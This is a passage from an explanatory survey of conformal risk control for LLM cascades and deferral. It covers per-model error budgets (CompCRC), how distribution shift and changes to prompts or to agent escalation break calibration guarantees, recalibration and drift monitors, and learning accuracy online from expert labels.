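Strict limits are even harder to guarantee with small samples. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model failed a 15% limit on unanswerable questions because it accepted one among 28. The observed share was under 4%, but the upper bound on the true share was 16%.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) points out that a rule that rejects every answer never exceeds its limit on accepted errors, so a report of zero violations means little without the share of answers accepted.

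### CompCRC: a budget for each model

Conformal risk control is harder to apply to a whole cascade because the thresholds interact. Lowering the first threshold can remove an accepted error if the first model answers a query correctly and the second model's wrong answer would have been accepted. The total number of accepted errors can therefore rise or fall as the first threshold is lowered.

Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing all the thresholds before the final check. Their method, CompCRC, divides the limit into a budget for each model. Because at most one model accepts each query, the accepted-error risks of the models add up to that of the cascade. The procedure uses separate data for each of three stages:

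1. **Construction.** On 255 queries, try up to eight ways of dividing the limit. For each, find the cheapest thresholds that keep every model within its budget and meet minimum standards for accuracy and cost.
2. **Selection.** On 1,000 other queries, choose the candidate with the lowest ratio of cost to accuracy.
3. **Certification.** Run the chosen cascade on a new set of 318 to 384 queries for each model, and check that (accepted errors + 1) ÷ (n + 1) is within that model's budget.

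On MMLU, a total error limit of 45% gave the first model an error budget of 26.3%. The model accepted 81 wrong answers out of 318 queries. Adding one to each count gives 82 ÷ 319, or 25.7%, which is within the budget, so the model passed. If any model fails this test, the system uses a fallback policy chosen in advance.

The cascade consisted of Llama 3.2 3B, GLM-4 9B and Qwen3 14B. All three models passed at the 45% limit on MMLU, GSM8K (school maths) and HellaSwag (choosing the best continuation of a text). The table compares the cascade with GLM alone on 300 test questions per benchmark:

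| Benchmark | Accepted-error risk | Cascade accuracy | GLM accuracy | GLM's saving over the cascade | Lowest limit that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 16.7% | 83.3% | 85.0% | 15% | 35% |
| GSM8K | 23.7% | 75.3% | 86.7% | 5% | 30% |
| HellaSwag | 35.0% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 3% | 40% |

A limit of 45% is very loose. Llama, the weakest model, got 25% of the MMLU questions wrong, so a system that accepted all its answers would have stayed well within the limit. GLM alone was cheaper and more accurate than the certified cascade on all three benchmarks. The last column may also be too optimistic, because the guarantee applies to a limit fixed in advance, not to the lowest one that passes.

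Sun and colleagues also compared CompCRC with a single check on the whole cascade's risk. CompCRC's accepted-error risk was 1.3 to 2.0 points lower, a difference of only four to six questions per benchmark. CompCRC cost 30% less on HellaSwag and 7% more on MMLU.

Separate budgets show which model causes a failure, but they can reject a cascade that meets the overall limit. For example, at a limit of 25% on GSM8K, the three checks added up to only 18.2%. The cascade still failed because Qwen accepted 11 wrong answers out of 384 and its budget allowed 10.

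The guarantee requires the certification and test questions to be exchangeable, which the MMLU figures make doubtful. The three models' accepted errors add up to about 40% of queries on the certification data, compared with 16.7% on the test questions. Chance can't plausibly explain so large a gap, so the test questions were probably easier. The difference happened to be in the safe direction. On the other two benchmarks, the certification and test figures are nearly equal.

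If no model's answer is accepted, the system returns the highest-scoring one, and a mistake there doesn't count towards the limit either. The system did this on only three test questions, all in GSM8K, but a stricter cascade would do it more often.

### What breaks the guarantee

All these guarantees fail when new queries stop resembling the calibration set. Kotte applied thresholds set on one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's error rate on the new data exceeded the limit. In 14 of them, the error rate among accepted answers also exceeded it.

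A change in the mix of queries can push accepted errors over the limit a threshold was set to enforce. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) calibrated a single threshold and then changed the proportions of different groups of questions, such as easy and hard ones. Accepted errors exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Giving each group its own threshold removed the violations for two of three models on a science exam, but the share of questions the system answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

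Changing the cheap model or its prompt also voids the guarantee, because the scores change even if the queries don't. Some cascades change the prompt by design. In Wu and colleagues' system, the strong model writes a strategy for each query it solves, and the system later adds the strategies for similar queries to the cheap model's prompt. This reduced calls to the strong model by up to 48%, but the threshold was calibrated before the strategies existed. Wu and colleagues argue that the threshold remains safe because strategies make accepted errors rarer without reducing the number of accepted answers. Their proof assumes this improvement, so a misleading strategy could still push accepted errors above the limit.

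### When escalation changes the next step

Agents, which are models that act in a series of steps, add another difficulty because each decision affects the queries that follow. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) built agents in which a small model proposes each action and a large model takes over when the small one is too uncertain. Their tests included ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as finding and heating an object.

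Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold using 100 episodes that the small model played alone, aiming for five calls to the large model per episode. With escalation switched on, the agents made only 2.9 to 3.7 calls on average, 26% to 43% fewer than planned. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that a call to the large model changes the situations the small model faces next, and so changes its later scores. Shorter episodes probably also contributed to the shortfall. Agents that escalated at random, without using the scores, fell short by a similar amount.

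Qwen3-80B still completed 81% of the tasks with help from GPT-5.2, compared with 68% alone. GPT-5.2 completed 78% alone. But the threshold was set to control the number of calls and did not limit errors. An error limit calibrated the same way would have had the same problem, because the agent meets different situations when it can escalate. Piatrashyn and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold during a warm-up run with escalation switched on. To guarantee a limit on errors, an engineer would also have to treat whole episodes as the exchangeable units, because the steps within an episode depend on each other.

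### Recalibrating with new labels

The simplest repair is to collect new labelled queries and choose the threshold again. Salem and colleagues report that recalibration can restore their method's guarantees after the prompt changes. The new threshold may accept fewer answers.

The labels must come from a random sample of the new queries, including those whose answers the cascade would accept. The limit applies to accepted answers, and labeling only escalated queries would leave those out.

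An engineer who expects a change can prepare by calibrating on two kinds of data. *SHIFT-JEV* set one threshold on ordinary data and another on data meant to resemble a future change, then used the stricter one. This gave the fewest violations, but the researchers noticed this only after seeing the results and want to confirm it on other changes.

Someone also has to notice when recalibration is necessary. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) computes an upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers in a recent window of queries. The bound stays valid no matter how often the operator checks it, so the system can stop accepting answers as soon as the bound exceeds the limit. Kotte tested a similar monitor that needs the correct label for every query. It approved none of the 16 transfers between datasets, but still accepted 65% to 97% of answers on data where the limit was achievable.

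Kotte also tried adjusting the threshold slightly after each query, but accepted errors exceeded the limit in the same 14 cases. This result is hard to interpret because the printed update rule lowers the threshold after too many errors, so the cascade would accept more answers.

### Learning how accurate a score is during use

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, start without a calibration set. Their system learns how often the model is right at each confidence level from the queries it escalates to human experts, whom they assume to be always right. It gets no labels for the answers it accepts, and the experts' labels arrive late because escalated queries wait in a queue.

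Using the observed accuracy directly is risky because a few early labels can make a confidence level look better than it is. The system then starts to accept answers at that level and receives no more labels that could correct the mistake. The proposed method, KL-PBD, uses a pessimistic estimate that approaches the observed accuracy as labels accumulate. Over a planned run of 100,000 queries, a level with 18 correct answers out of 20 counts as 34% accurate, and one with 1,800 out of 2,000 counts as 86% accurate. The system therefore escalates queries at a new confidence level at first, which also supplies the labels it needs.

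The team tested this with agreement among 20 sampled answers as the score. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the larger of two Qwen models was right only 79% of the time when all its samples agreed, and the smaller one 68%. A system that treated the agreement score as the probability of being correct had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost on MedMCQA as the best version of KL-PBD. On maths questions, where agreement predicted correctness better, the same approach was often competitive with the basic version of KL-PBD.

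KL-PBD minimizes a combined penalty for errors, expert reviews and waiting, so it doesn't guarantee a limit on accepted errors. It also assumes that accuracy at each confidence level stays the same. Once it consistently accepts answers at a given level, it gets no new labels for that level, so only random checks of accepted answers would reveal a later drop in accuracy.
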